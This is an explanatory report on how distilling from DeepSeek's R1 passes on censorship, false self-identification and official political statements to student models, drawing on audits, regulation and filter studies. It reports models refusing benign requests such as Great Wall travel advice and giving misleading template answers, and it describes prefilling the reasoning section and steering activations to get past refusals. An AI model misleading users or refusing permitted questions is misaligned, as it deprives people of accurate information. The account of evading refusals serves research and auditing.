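# Censorship, false identity and political slant in models trained on other developers' outputs

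## Training a model on another developer's outputs

Distillation is the practice of training one language model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers like the method because a small student can learn much of a stronger model's skill at mathematics or programming from a modest collection of worked answers. The student can also learn to give the teacher's name and developer as its own, to decline the subjects the teacher declines, and to repeat any official positions the teacher recites, whether or not the student's developer wants this.

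An early example comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in January 2025 released R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, along with six smaller models trained on R1's output. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) put about 10,000 politically sensitive questions on China to all six. One odd question was how questions about Tiananmen Square were affecting "our virtual citizen credits". In the part of its reply meant for reasoning, one of the models identified itself as DeepSeek-R1, an assistant from DeepSeek. It then apologised and declined to answer.

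The model that gave this reply was one of six students, not DeepSeek-R1 itself. Its weights (the billions of numbers, also called parameters, that determine how a model behaves) started as those of another developer's model. Two of the students started from Llama, made by the American company Meta, and four from Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The printed example doesn't identify which student gave the reply, though the explanation depends on which model it started from.

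Such replies are also rare in the students. Naseh and colleagues found them for at most about three in a thousand of these questions. When Fortune (2025) ran the eight-billion-parameter student on a laptop, the model answered questions about the Tiananmen massacre and the suppression of the Uyghurs, and it gave information about Xi Jinping. It refused only when asked whether Xi had done anything bad, though it answered the same question about Donald Trump. The only student of that size is a Llama, so a model of American origin showed at least one politically uneven refusal after DeepSeek's training, but it didn't have anything like a general ban on Chinese politics.

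### How distillation works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, picks one, appends it and repeats. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually come next in the training text. Most training happens in pre-training, on a very large amount of general text. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report on a model of the same name, puts the main pre-training run at 30 trillion tokens. Post-training follows, on far less data, and sets how the model answers, including its tone, its format and what it refuses. Distillation from another developer's model usually happens in post-training. The developer starts from an existing model, called the base model, which may be fresh from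 pre-training or may already have had some post-training.

The developer collects prompts, such as mathematics problems, programming tasks and a range of ordinary questions. The teacher answers each one, and the developer stores the answer along with any visible reasoning. The developer then filters out mathematics with the wrong result, code that fails its tests and garbled text. The remaining pairs of prompt and answer become the training set. These filters are unlikely to catch a fluent statement that Taiwan has always belonged to China unless the developer also checks for such claims.

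The training set can be small. In their own distillation run, Naseh and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model for five passes over 1,000 examples. Its score rose from 77.0 to 84.6 per cent on MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, and from 33.8 to 41.9 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its score did not improve on AIME 2024, a harder mathematics contest.

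In mathematical terms, let the tokens of a teacher's answer be y₁, y₂ and so on. At position t the student sees the context cₜ, which is the prompt plus the teacher's tokens up to that point, and gives each possible next token v a probability q(v | cₜ). Training on the answer means making this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

L = − Σₜ log q(yₜ | cₜ)

The loss falls as the student puts more probability on the tokens that the teacher wrote. Developers use the same loss to train on human text, and anyone who can collect the teacher's answers can compute it.

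A richer method compares the student with everything the teacher might have written at each position. If p(v | cₜ) is the teacher's probability for token v, the student minimises

D = Σₜ Σᵥ p(v | cₜ) · log [ p(v | cₜ) / q(v | cₜ) ]

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over positions, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match. The two losses are lowest for the same student when averaged over unlimited, unfiltered samples from the teacher. In practice, a developer has one or a few answers per prompt and has filtered them, so the choice of loss matters.

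Suppose the teacher begins its answer to a question about China with "Sorry" 2 per cent of the time and with "The" otherwise, while the student gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.01 per cent. A single sampled answer will most likely begin with "The", and training on it makes the student even less likely to refuse. One time in fifty, the sample is a refusal, and the loss at the first position is about 9.2 (in natural logarithms), which produces a very large correction. Sampled text therefore passes on a rare habit through the few examples that show it. Matching the teacher's full probabilities would instead raise "Sorry" towards 2 per cent on every such prompt, including those the teacher happened to answer.

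Full matching needs access that outsiders seldom have. MAI-Thinking-1 has a vocabulary of 200,019 entries, so full matching would require that many teacher probabilities for every token of every answer. Someone who holds the teacher's weights can compute them, but most commercial services return only text, or text with the probabilities of a few leading candidates. The two models must also divide text into the same tokens, or the developer must translate between vocabularies. For these reasons, distillation from another company's product nearly always means training on sampled answers. DeepSeek also trained its student models on samples from R1, although it owned R1 and could have computed all the probabilities.

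### Outputs, weights and stray text

News reports tend to confuse three ways in which one model can be derived from another. Fortune, for instance, explained that DeepSeek's small models were Llama and Qwen models with R1's knowledge added, but then called the one on its laptop a "version" of R1. That word suggests a smaller R1, but the model on the laptop contained none of R1's weights.

In distillation, the student receives only text from the teacher. It can learn habits that appear in that text, such as a turn of phrase, a company name or a stock apology. How much it learns depends heavily on which prompts the developer sent. If none of them asked about Chinese politics, the student lacks the most obvious source of the teacher's censorship, but it may still generalize from a few stray refusals more broadly than anyone intended.

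Training on a model's outputs differs from training its weights further, which anyone can do when a developer publishes a model with open weights, meaning that others may download, run and alter the parameters. The result is a derivative model, such as Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1, which is DeepSeek-R1 with additional training. A derivative starts with all of its parent's behaviour, including behaviour that no tester has yet found, and loses only what the new training changes. If a derivative of R1 refuses a question on Tiananmen Square, it most likely inherited the refusal from R1, whereas a student's refusal must come from its training data or its own base model.

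A model can also learn from another developer's outputs without anyone intending it. Developers pre-train on the web, which now holds many chatbot transcripts, machine-written articles and published sets of model answers. A new model may pick up fragments from these, such as another assistant's name or its standard form of refusal. The effect is probably patchy, since the fragments sit among trillions of tokens of other material, but this kind of contact is the hardest to rule out. Microsoft AI used no model-written synthetic data and no open-source training datasets in pre-training, and it excluded huggingface.co, the main public repository for models and datasets, along with similar sites. For the rest of the web it claims only to "make an effort" to remove AI-generated content, which seems the right level of confidence for pages crawled as late as September 2025. It also used a small Qwen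 model to find documents with near-identical meaning, so another developer's model influenced which texts stayed in, though it wrote none of them.

A system prompt can also make a model appear to have inherited behavior from another developer's model. Most chat services place this block of operator instructions before the user's text, and it often tells the model its name and what to avoid. A model that gives the wrong name under an unknown system prompt may just be following those instructions. This is one reason researchers prefer to download open weights and run them privately, where they control all of the model's input.

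### DeepSeek's six students and their bases

DeepSeek trained its student models on about 800,000 samples, according to Naseh and colleagues, citing the company's own paper. The Qwen-based students have 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the Llama-based ones have 8 and 70 billion. R1 itself has 671 billion, far too many for an ordinary computer, and the students are largely meant to make its reasoning available to people who cannot run it. DeepSeek reported that the students matched models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-mini on mathematics and coding tests.

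Each of the six could therefore have inherited a given trait from the Qwen or Llama model that supplied its starting weights or from the R1 outputs it was trained on. The source is hard to identify for the Qwen-based students, because Alibaba operates under the same government as DeepSeek and users of its Qwen chatbot have met censorship much like R1's. If one of these students refuses to discuss Tiananmen Square, the refusal may have nothing to do with R1. Meta had no comparable reason to train Llama to avoid the subject, so the same refusal from a Llama-based student is much stronger evidence that the behavior came from DeepSeek's data.

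That reasoning rests on an assumption about Llama that one can test by asking the base model the same questions. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) did this in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, comparing Llama-3.3-70B with the 70-billion-parameter student that DeepSeek built on it. Both models refused requests about fraud, weapons and self-harm, but they differed on political topics. Llama would discuss Taiwan, Tibet, human rights, the Chinese political system and the COVID-19 pandemic, while the student refused on all of them. The student's typical refusal was an empty reasoning section followed by a one-line apology.

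Since the two models share a starting point, the difference must have arisen in DeepSeek's training, but it is less certain what in that training caused it. Rager and colleagues note that their method cannot distinguish a refusal that a developer trained in on purpose from one that the model generalised from other data, and that doing so would require access to the data. Their results also seem at odds with the very low refusal rate that Naseh and colleagues report for the same student, though the tests differed considerably. Rager and colleagues had the model write six requests on each topic and counted the topic as refused if at least half of them failed, whereas most of Naseh and colleagues' questions came from Reddit and Twitter. A model could well refuse many blunt requests about Tibet and still answer most of what people on Reddit ask. The comparison with the base model supports the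 claim that a Llama acquired political refusals from DeepSeek's training, but it does not establish how often they occur.

A better control would be a second model trained from the same Llama model on different data. At the smaller size, Tulu-3-8B comes close. Its developers published their safety training data, and it started from the same Llama-3.1-8B as DeepSeek's eight-billion-parameter student. Rager and colleagues caution against reading much into that comparison because the two training recipes differ in nearly every respect, including the kind of data and the order of the stages.

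### Who distils, and Microsoft's reasons for stopping

DeepSeek was distilling from its own model, so it knew exactly where the answers came from. Many developers use another developer's model instead. *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own*, a 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Microsoft distilled its Phi family of small models from OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5, and built MAI-DS-R1 on DeepSeek's weights. Those cases are public, but developers have also accused one another of doing the same thing covertly.

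Microsoft argues against training on another developer's outputs. It says it trained MAI-Thinking-1, released in June 2026, from scratch without distillation from any third-party model. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026) says that "capabilities should be learned, not inherited". The company concedes that imitation is faster, but says an imitating model stays tied to the design choices of the model it copies and copes badly with new situations. The technical report adds that skills learned by imitation are not robust enough to sustain long runs of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model improves by trial and reward. A further argument is that a developer must be able to account for what shaped a model to fully understand its behaviour or credibly improve it. Suleyman (2026), the head of Microsoft AI, also cites long-term self-sufficiency and "models you can trust"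 in *Building a hill-climbing machine*.

Testing the claim about adaptability would require two models that differ only in whether they were distilled, and neither the announcement nor Suleyman's post includes such a comparison. By Microsoft's own tests, MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0 per cent on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest, a little above Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and below Claude Opus 4.6. That is evidence that a well-funded developer can build a decent model without a rival's outputs, but it doesn't do much to show whether a distilled model would have been harder to steer. Microsoft also has commercial reasons to make this claim. It sells to companies that care about where their software comes from, and in April 2026 it loosened its exclusive ties with OpenAI.

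The accountability argument is stronger, and it is the one that applies to censorship and false names, although Microsoft mentions neither. It does not require giving up all distillation. Suleyman writes of "zero distillation", but Microsoft distilled the released model from three specialist models it had trained, one for science and mathematics, one for coding, and one for helpfulness and safety. Distillation from these models can pass on traits as easily as distillation from any others. But if MAI-Thinking-1 refuses a request unexpectedly, Microsoft can examine the three teachers and how it trained them, which it could not do with GPT-4.

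## What DeepSeek's models refuse and what they say instead

When a user asks R1 for the historical background to Taiwan's independence movement, it replies, without describing the movement, that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times, that the Chinese government opposes separatism, and that reunification will come under the Communist Party. When asked about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, R1 apologises and declines to answer. In both replies, the section where R1 normally writes out its reasoning is empty. Naseh and colleagues give these replies as examples of a behaviour they went on to record about 10,000 times. A model trained on R1's outputs could learn to respond in either way.

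### Global and local censorship

Nearly all commercial language models refuse some requests. Naseh and colleagues call it global censorship when R1 and a set of reference models from other developers, such as OpenAI's o1, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, all decline a topic. Examples include instructions for making explosives or breaking into computer networks. Local censorship occurs when the model under test restricts its answers on a topic that the reference models discuss freely. The definition covers misleading answers as well as refusals, which matters a great deal for R1. Because it depends on comparison with the reference models, it excludes any subject that they all avoid for bad reasons.

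R1 censored many of the prompts in an existing public set of 1,156 on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. But OpenAI's o3-mini-high also declined about 83 per cent of them. Many of the prompts asked for something harmful in a Chinese setting, so R1's refusals were weak evidence of political censorship.

Naseh and colleagues therefore built their own set. They began with 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet but remain in the archive of China Digital Times, an independent bilingual news organisation. They drew up a list of sensitive keywords from these articles and the rest of the site, then used ChatGPT to help reduce it to 96 categories of people, events and broader subjects. GPT-4o wrote 1,164 questions on these categories. To find questions written by real people, the researchers searched two public collections of Reddit and Twitter posts, each with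 about 85 million entries. They discarded any prompt that o3-mini-high, GPT-4o or Llama-3-8B-Instruct flagged as unsafe, gave the rest to R1, and kept only those that R1 censored, which left about 10,030 English prompts.

R1 censors 100 per cent of these prompts in English because the researchers discarded every prompt it answered in the last step, so the figure does not measure how often R1 censors ordinary questions about China. About 1,030 of the original 1,164 GPT-4o questions are in the final set, so R1 must have censored roughly nine in ten of them, but GPT-4o wrote them specifically about subjects that Chinese censors target.

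### Template answers, languages and tasks

Of the censored replies, 97.3 per cent were template answers like the one on Taiwan, and 2.7 per cent were explicit refusals. A developer who tried to keep censorship out of a training set by searching the teacher's answers for apologies would miss almost all of it, because template answers are fluent and roughly on topic. The best clue is the empty reasoning section, which is lost if the developer has stored only the final answers.

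Naseh and colleagues also ran a test that did not depend on R1's earlier replies. GPT-4.1 wrote 30 new questions for each of the 96 categories, 2,880 in all. R1 censored every question in 66 categories and more than 90 per cent in 86. The lowest rate, 67 per cent, was for the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's disastrous economic campaign of the late 1950s. This test is the better evidence of how thoroughly R1 censors, but its categories cover subjects that Chinese censors police. It shows that R1 censors most direct questions on those subjects, not that it censors most questions about China.

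The researchers then had GPT-4o translate all 10,030 prompts into three other languages. R1 censored 99.6 per cent of them in Chinese, 81.3 per cent in Korean and 61.2 per cent in Farsi. The comparison with English is somewhat unfair because the set includes prompts that R1 censored in English by chance but leaves out any it would censor only in Farsi. Naseh and colleagues suggest that the differences may reflect how much DeepSeek's training emphasised each language. Even if so, the Farsi rate is surprisingly high, since DeepSeek presumably had little reason to write censored examples in Farsi. The censorship probably spread there from other languages.

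The form of a request matters even more than its language. When the researchers asked R1 to summarise or translate the archive's deleted articles and 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects, they found no censorship. R1 will apparently translate articles on subjects it won't answer questions about. A developer who used R1 only for summaries and translations might therefore collect no censored examples, even from sensitive material.

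### DeepSeek-V3 and QwQ-32B on the same prompts

DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model of December 2024, contributed to R1's training. On the same 10,030 prompts, it gave 1,296 template answers and 48 refusals, which together made up 13.4 per cent of its responses. Most of the refusals concerned Tiananmen Square. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, clearly refused only 13 of the prompts, mostly on Tiananmen. In one published example, it discussed the killings in its reasoning before declining to summarise them.

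Any model will look freer than R1 on prompts that the researchers chose because R1 censored them. The count for QwQ-32B also covers clear refusals, so it may leave out the kind of slanted answers that make up most of R1's censorship. Even so, the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain a drop from 100 per cent to 13 per cent. DeepSeek most likely introduced or greatly strengthened much of R1's censorship in the training that separates R1 from V3. If so, V3's outputs would have exposed a student model to far less censorship than R1's, though DeepSeek released the two models within two months of each other.

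The QwQ result seems inconsistent with the complaints about Qwen's chatbot. Naseh and colleagues found that the same model was much stricter on Alibaba's website than on a private computer, which suggests that something outside the model's weights causes the difference.

### Filters on hosted services

Post-training trains avoidance into a model's weights, as Lin explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026). A company that offers a model as a service can also add separate filters, which are not included when someone downloads the weights.

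In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) studied such filters on five Chinese services in March 2025. They used an automated browser to ask each service 80 questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, repeating each question five times. They also decrypted the traffic between the browser and each company's server to compare what the server sent with what a user would have seen. DeepSeek's service was running V3 with web search switched on.

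They found blocking at three points. Some questions never reached the model because the server immediately returned an error. In other cases the server searched the web, sent the results and then stopped. In the third kind of block, the service cut off an answer that was already appearing on the screen and replaced it with a warning. For example, when asked who leads China, Qwen's server returned a correct reply naming Xi Jinping, but the user saw only a notice about inappropriate content. On DeepSeek and Qwen, blocked answers were on average close in length to finished ones, so the services were hiding answers the models had already produced.

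DeepSeek's service blocked 88 of the 240 versions of the questions at least once. Baidu's blocked 186, Kimi (from the company Moonshot AI) 117, Qwen 62 and ByteDance's Doubao 14. The study did not count refusals by the model itself as blocks, so a service with a low count may still refuse many questions. Blocks on incoming questions were almost perfectly consistent between runs, but of the 349 questions that had an answer cut off partway through, only 29 had it cut off in all five runs. The model words its answer differently each time, and the wording determines whether the filter cuts it off.

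A filter is mostly a smaller problem for distillation than censorship in the weights. DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen mark a blocked answer with an error code, so a developer can detect the answer and discard it. Doubao instead ends the answer with an ordinary-looking apology, which could easily get into a training set.

One result seems to contradict the view that R1's censorship is in its weights. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared R1 with a group of mostly Western models on 100 questions about sensitive Chinese topics. R1's answers differed from the group's in all ten categories, but the answers from a copy hosted on Amazon's cloud did not. On 100 questions about American politics, the two versions were nearly indistinguishable. If the censorship were in the weights, Amazon's copy should have shown it too.

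One possible explanation is the way a host starts the model's answer. Naseh and colleagues got R1 past its censorship on 97.9 per cent of their prompts by starting its reasoning section with the words "Okay, the user is asking", repeated where necessary. A host whose software starts that section automatically could unintentionally have much the same effect. This is a conjecture about Amazon's set-up, but it would allow both findings to be true. It also means that the developer of a student model needs to know which host supplied R1's answers, because the same weights can give censored answers on one host but not on another.

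### Chinese rules and the 145-question comparison

China regulates chatbots much as it regulates social media, by making companies responsible for the content and checking on them. The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services of 2023, which Pan and Xu (2026) describe in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. Under Article 17, a service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before it opens to the public. According to the regulator, 238 services completed this filing in 2024. Article 21 penalises violations under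 existing laws on cybersecurity and data.

Pan and Xu also list a duty to prevent illegal content through screening and retraining. A company can screen with a filter on its website, but retraining changes the model's weights, and if the company publishes those weights, the rules affect users outside China. The regulator's audits may also have shaped the form of the censorship. Pan and Xu cite a Carnegie Endowment account in which auditors looked for high rates of "appropriate responses" to political questions. An official statement on Taiwan would presumably satisfy such an auditor better than a refusal. That would fit R1's heavy use of template answers, but it is a guess based on the incentives, not a documented account of what DeepSeek did.

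Pan and Xu asked four models from China and five from elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that censors had suppressed on social media, and they generally asked each question in 100 separate conversations. With Chinese-language prompts, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. None of the five models from outside China refused more than 2.8 per cent of the time.

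DeepSeek also had the highest share of completely inaccurate answers, around 22 per cent, against 6 to 10 per cent for the non-Chinese models. Some of these answers disputed the question's premise or left out the central fact, and others were made up. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Pan and Xu counted refusals by searching for short replies with phrases such as "sorry" or "I cannot", a method that would miss most template answers. DeepSeek's 36 per cent refusal rate therefore probably underestimates its local censorship.

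The censorship can also affect questions that don't seem political. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice on the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao. A developer who removed every political prompt from a distillation set would still leave in a question like that.

Pan and Xu's results suggest that regulation is at least part of why Chinese models refuse more. Switching language made less difference than switching between Chinese and non-Chinese models. If gaps in Chinese-language training data were the whole explanation, a model should refuse much less in English. The gap between the two groups also mostly closed on 30 less sensitive political questions, where the Chinese models should still have done badly if they were just weaker or served a different market. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model whose tested version came out before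 the Interim Measures took effect, refused the least.

Pan and Xu warn that their study is observational and compares models at particular moments, so it does not establish that regulation caused the censorship. ChatGLM is a single case, and its academic origins could explain its openness just as well. Regulation is still the most plausible main cause, because the rules give companies a strong reason to censor their models and the results on the 30 less sensitive questions count against the simplest alternative explanations. But the data cannot show how much of the censorship companies trained in deliberately and how much came from training on text that was already censored.

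### Audits of newer models

In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tested R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528 and DeepSeek V3.1. Its announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, reports that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. The framing is hardly neutral, since CAISI has a mandate to assess "adversary" AI and the announcement opens with the commerce secretary's praise for American dominance. The ratio also doesn't show how often either group repeated these narratives.

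That December, CAISI published rates for a Moonshot AI model in *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. In Chinese, the model agreed on average with about 26 per cent of the party talking points CAISI checked for, which was close to the rate for R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. The figure was 7 per cent in English and lower still in Spanish and Arabic, so an audit in English alone would have missed most of the problem. The 26 per cent is also a useful corrective to the near-total rates in Naseh and colleagues' work, although CAISI counted talking points and Naseh and colleagues counted censored replies.

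Neither of CAISI's 2026 reports includes a censorship test. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) covers capability and cost, and *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers those as well as security and safeguards against misuse. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and cautions that the developer's service might give different results.

Other researchers tested the newer models in *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which measures whether a model will help produce material for influence operations rather than just answer questions. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 per cent of requests involving benign claims but only 18 per cent of those involving claims critical of China. The drop was 55 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 64 for Moonshot's Kimi K3, but less than 10 for ten of the nineteen models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the China-critical requests than with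 the benign ones, so the China-critical requests can't simply have been more objectionable. Some of Kimi K3's drop comes from Moonshot's service, which blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts before the model could answer. Those blocks could account for up to 27.5 of the 64 points.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compares the rate at which models explicitly refuse English prompts about China with the rate for prompts about other countries. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives a difference, here called the matched gap, that excludes a model's general tendency to refuse.

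| Model | Refusals, China (%) | Refusals, other countries (%) | Matched gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 90.3 | 11.1 | 79 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7 | 11.1 | 74 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 70.8 | 12.5 | 58 |
| Doubao | 98.6 | 61.1 | 38 |

Doubao refuses most often but has the smallest gap, because it also refuses most prompts about other countries. Much of its refusal is of politics in general, so the raw rate overstates its local censorship. DeepSeek's 90 per cent contrasts with R1, which rarely refused outright and usually gave a template answer. Either DeepSeek's censorship has changed form since R1, or these prompts draw refusals where ordinary questions would draw official statements. The difference matters to developers who distil from these models, because explicit refusals are much easier to find and delete than official statements.

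## Censored answers that reach the student as training examples

A student learns a censored answer the same way it learns a worked algebra solution, because the training loss is computed the same way for both. If a developer keeps one of R1's template answers on Taiwan, the stored example contains the question, the markers that open and close the reasoning section with nothing between them, and the official statement.

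Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, examined what DeepSeek's students write directly after the marker that opens the reasoning section. A single line break there leads to ordinary reasoning, while a double line break leads to an empty section and then the answer. Much of what a student learns from R1's censored replies may therefore be to write one token, the double line break, when a question is sensitive.

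### The six students on R1's censored prompts

Naseh and colleagues gave DeepSeek's six students the 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored. Each student censored between 0.15 and 0.30 per cent of them, or about 15 to 30 answers. The 70-billion-parameter Llama censored the fewest and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen the most. The smaller Llama censored about 25, close to the Qwen students' counts, so a Chinese base model made little visible difference in this test.

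Most of the censored answers concerned the Tiananmen Square massacre. R1 left the reasoning section empty in its censored answers, but the students usually wrote something there, not always coherently, before refusing or reciting an official position. The reply about "virtual citizen credits" was one example. Only about seven of the largest Qwen student's censored answers had an empty reasoning section, and none of the two Llamas' did.

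Naseh and colleagues think it plausible that some censored samples got into DeepSeek's distillation set, but they left the question to later work. A few stray samples would explain such low rates if a student needed many examples to learn censorship, but their own distillation experiment suggests that it needs very few.

### Adding Taiwan answers to a reasoning set

Naseh and colleagues extended the small distillation run described earlier, in which they trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning examples. They made several copies of that set and added between zero and 30 of R1's template answers on Taiwan to each. They trained a separate student on each copy and tested it on 200 other Taiwan questions from their collection. GPT-4.1 judged whether each reply was censored.

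With 30 short answers added, making up 2.9 per cent of a training set of 1,030, the student censored its replies to 191 of the 200 questions about Taiwan, or 95.5 per cent. With only ten added, chosen at random and making up 1.0 per cent of a set of 1,010, it censored 82 per cent. Training ran for five passes, so the student saw each added answer five times.

The researchers also varied which ten answers they added. In one version, GPT-4.1 sorted the Taiwan questions into ten narrower subjects, and the researchers took one clearly worded question from each. This raised the rate to 84.5 per cent, a difference of five questions out of 200, which could easily be chance. In another version, they replaced all ten template answers with the same refusal sentence, and the student then censored 98.5 per cent.

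Naseh and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence is easier to memorise. The scoring may also explain part of the gap, because their classifier always counts a refusal as censorship but does not count a political statement that partly answers the question. Either way, deleting every apology would remove the most potent examples but leave the template answers, and ten of those were enough to produce a censorship rate of 82 per cent.

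As the researchers added more Taiwan answers to the training set, the student's censorship rate also rose on 200 questions from ten other sensitive categories, though less steeply. The student also answered more biology, chemistry and physics questions without any reasoning. Such answers aren't necessarily wrong, but a developer distils from R1 largely to get the reasoning. The make-up of the training set probably contributed to the spread of censorship, since a set of reasoning problems presumably has few ordinary answers about China to teach the student where the censorship should stop.

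Benchmark scores showed almost no sign of the censored answers. On GPQA Diamond, the science test, students trained with added answers scored between 41.9 and 46.0 per cent, against 41.9 without them. Scores on the AIME contest varied with no pattern. MATH 500 is the one possible exception, since all six students with added answers scored below the 84.6 per cent of the student without them. But the score was 3.6 points lower with one added answer and 3.4 points lower with 30, so it is more likely that the run without added answers scored a bit high by luck than that censorship lowered the other scores.

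The evidence covers only Taiwan, and Alibaba may already have trained Qwen, the base model, towards official positions on that topic. If so, the added answers may have strengthened an existing tendency. Censorship rose with the number of added answers, which shows that they had an effect, but ten of them might not have the same effect on a Llama model.

### Audits that found far more censorship

Some audits found DeepSeek's students almost uncensored, but other audits of the same models did not. If ten censored answers are enough to censor a student, the first finding is surprising. One explanation could be that DeepSeek's 800,000 samples contained almost no censored answers, because its prompts were mostly about other subjects or its filters removed those answers.

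Cyberey and Evans tested three of the Qwen students on 1,455 prompts from two public collections of questions likely to offend the Chinese Communist Party. They searched each answer for refusal phrases and recorded whether its reasoning section was empty.

| Student | Censored, according to Naseh and colleagues (%) | Refused, according to Cyberey and Evans (%) | Empty reasoning section, according to Cyberey and Evans (%) |
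|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 0.26 | 25.0 | 59.8 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.29 | 32.4 | 75.3 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 0.29 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 0.30 | 43.6 | 74.8 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.25 | not tested | not tested |
| Llama, 70 billion | 0.15 | not tested | not tested |

Nearly all the refusals on these prompts came with an empty reasoning section. A further 33 to 44 per cent of answers, depending on the student, also had an empty reasoning section but contained no refusal phrase. Many of these were official statements like those R1 gives. When asked about the geopolitical consequences of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, the largest of the three students replied that there was no so-called "Taiwan issue". The students mostly refused prompts about Falun Gong (a spiritual movement that China bans), the Cultural Revolution and the Tiananmen protests, and mostly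 gave official statements about Taiwan and Tibet.

The seven-billion-parameter student also used official language when no one had asked about China. When asked how to use brainwashing to change someone's beliefs, it answered that "in China, we adhere to the core socialist values". This looks like the spread that Naseh and colleagues saw after adding Taiwan answers, though it is a single example.

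Both prompt collections give reason to distrust the refusal rates. One appears to be the public set that Naseh and colleagues rejected because so many of its prompts asked for something harmful. But Cyberey and Evans also ran 513 plainly harmful prompts, and the students left the reasoning section empty on no more than about 5 per cent of those, against 60 to 75 per cent of the political ones, so harmfulness cannot explain most of the difference. The other collection contains prompts chosen because an earlier Qwen model refused them, so it over-represents whatever censorship the students inherited from Alibaba.

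The form of the answers helps to separate the two sources. The Qwen base models did not write a separate reasoning section, so the students must have learned to leave that section empty from DeepSeek's data. One published refusal from the seven-billion-parameter student also repeats R1's wording, including "I am an AI assistant designed to provide helpful and harmless responses". A student is unlikely to produce that sentence by generalising from mathematics. DeepSeek's distillation set therefore almost certainly contained censored answers, a stronger conclusion than Naseh and colleagues drew. Alibaba's training may still have made the Qwen students quicker to learn from those answers.

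The Llama students matter here because Meta gave them no such head start. Rager and colleagues checked 300 responses from the 70-billion-parameter Llama student, half of them refusals, and found that the reasoning section was empty in 96 per cent of the refusals. But only 60 per cent of the responses with an empty section were refusals, so an empty section alone is weak evidence of a refusal in this student. The others included short answers to harmless questions and longer answers in line with official Chinese positions. An empty section does not usually cause a refusal either, since forcing the section to be empty on 100 harmless questions produced only three refusals.

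The American search company Perplexity also tested this student, to compare it with a model that Perplexity had trained to be free of censorship. *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B*, the page that accompanies Perplexity's model, gives DeepSeek's student a score of 80.53 for "China Censorship", apparently a percentage. The test used more than 1,000 examples in several languages, and human annotators and language models judged whether each answer was evasive or overly sanitised. Perplexity had an interest in making DeepSeek's student look bad next to its own model, which scored 0.2. Even so, 80 per cent is far above the 0.15 per cent that Naseh and colleagues found.

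### Whether a student can skip its reasoning

The gap of more than a hundredfold between these audits seems better explained by how each team started the student's reply than by the differences in their prompts. R1 censored its answers to all 10,030 prompts, so any student that had learned much from R1 should have censored a fair number of them.

According to Cyberey and Evans, DeepSeek recommends making the model reason by starting its reply with the marker that opens the reasoning section, followed by a single line break. Cyberey and Evans supplied the marker without the line break so that the student could either reason or leave the section empty. Naseh and colleagues don't state which form they used for the students. If they followed the recommendation, they kept the students from skipping the reasoning, much as they did with R1 when they got past nearly all its censorship.

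Two details of their results support this, though neither proves it. The students left the section empty on less than 0.1 per cent of the prompts, whereas Cyberey and Evans found it empty on most of theirs. The printed reply about virtual citizen credits also includes the closing marker but not the opening one, as one would expect if the opening marker was part of the prompt. Running each student on the same prompts with and without the line break could easily settle the matter.

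Another experiment by Cyberey and Evans supports this explanation. They adjusted the seven-billion-parameter student's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, to make it more likely to begin reasoning. The student could then list reasons why Tiananmen is a taboo subject in China, including government censorship, so it had the knowledge and would output it once it started to reason.

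The same explanation helps account for the apparent disagreement between Naseh and colleagues and Rager and colleagues about the Llama student. The two groups used different prompts, and Rager and colleagues also let the student leave its reasoning section empty, which it did in almost every refusal.

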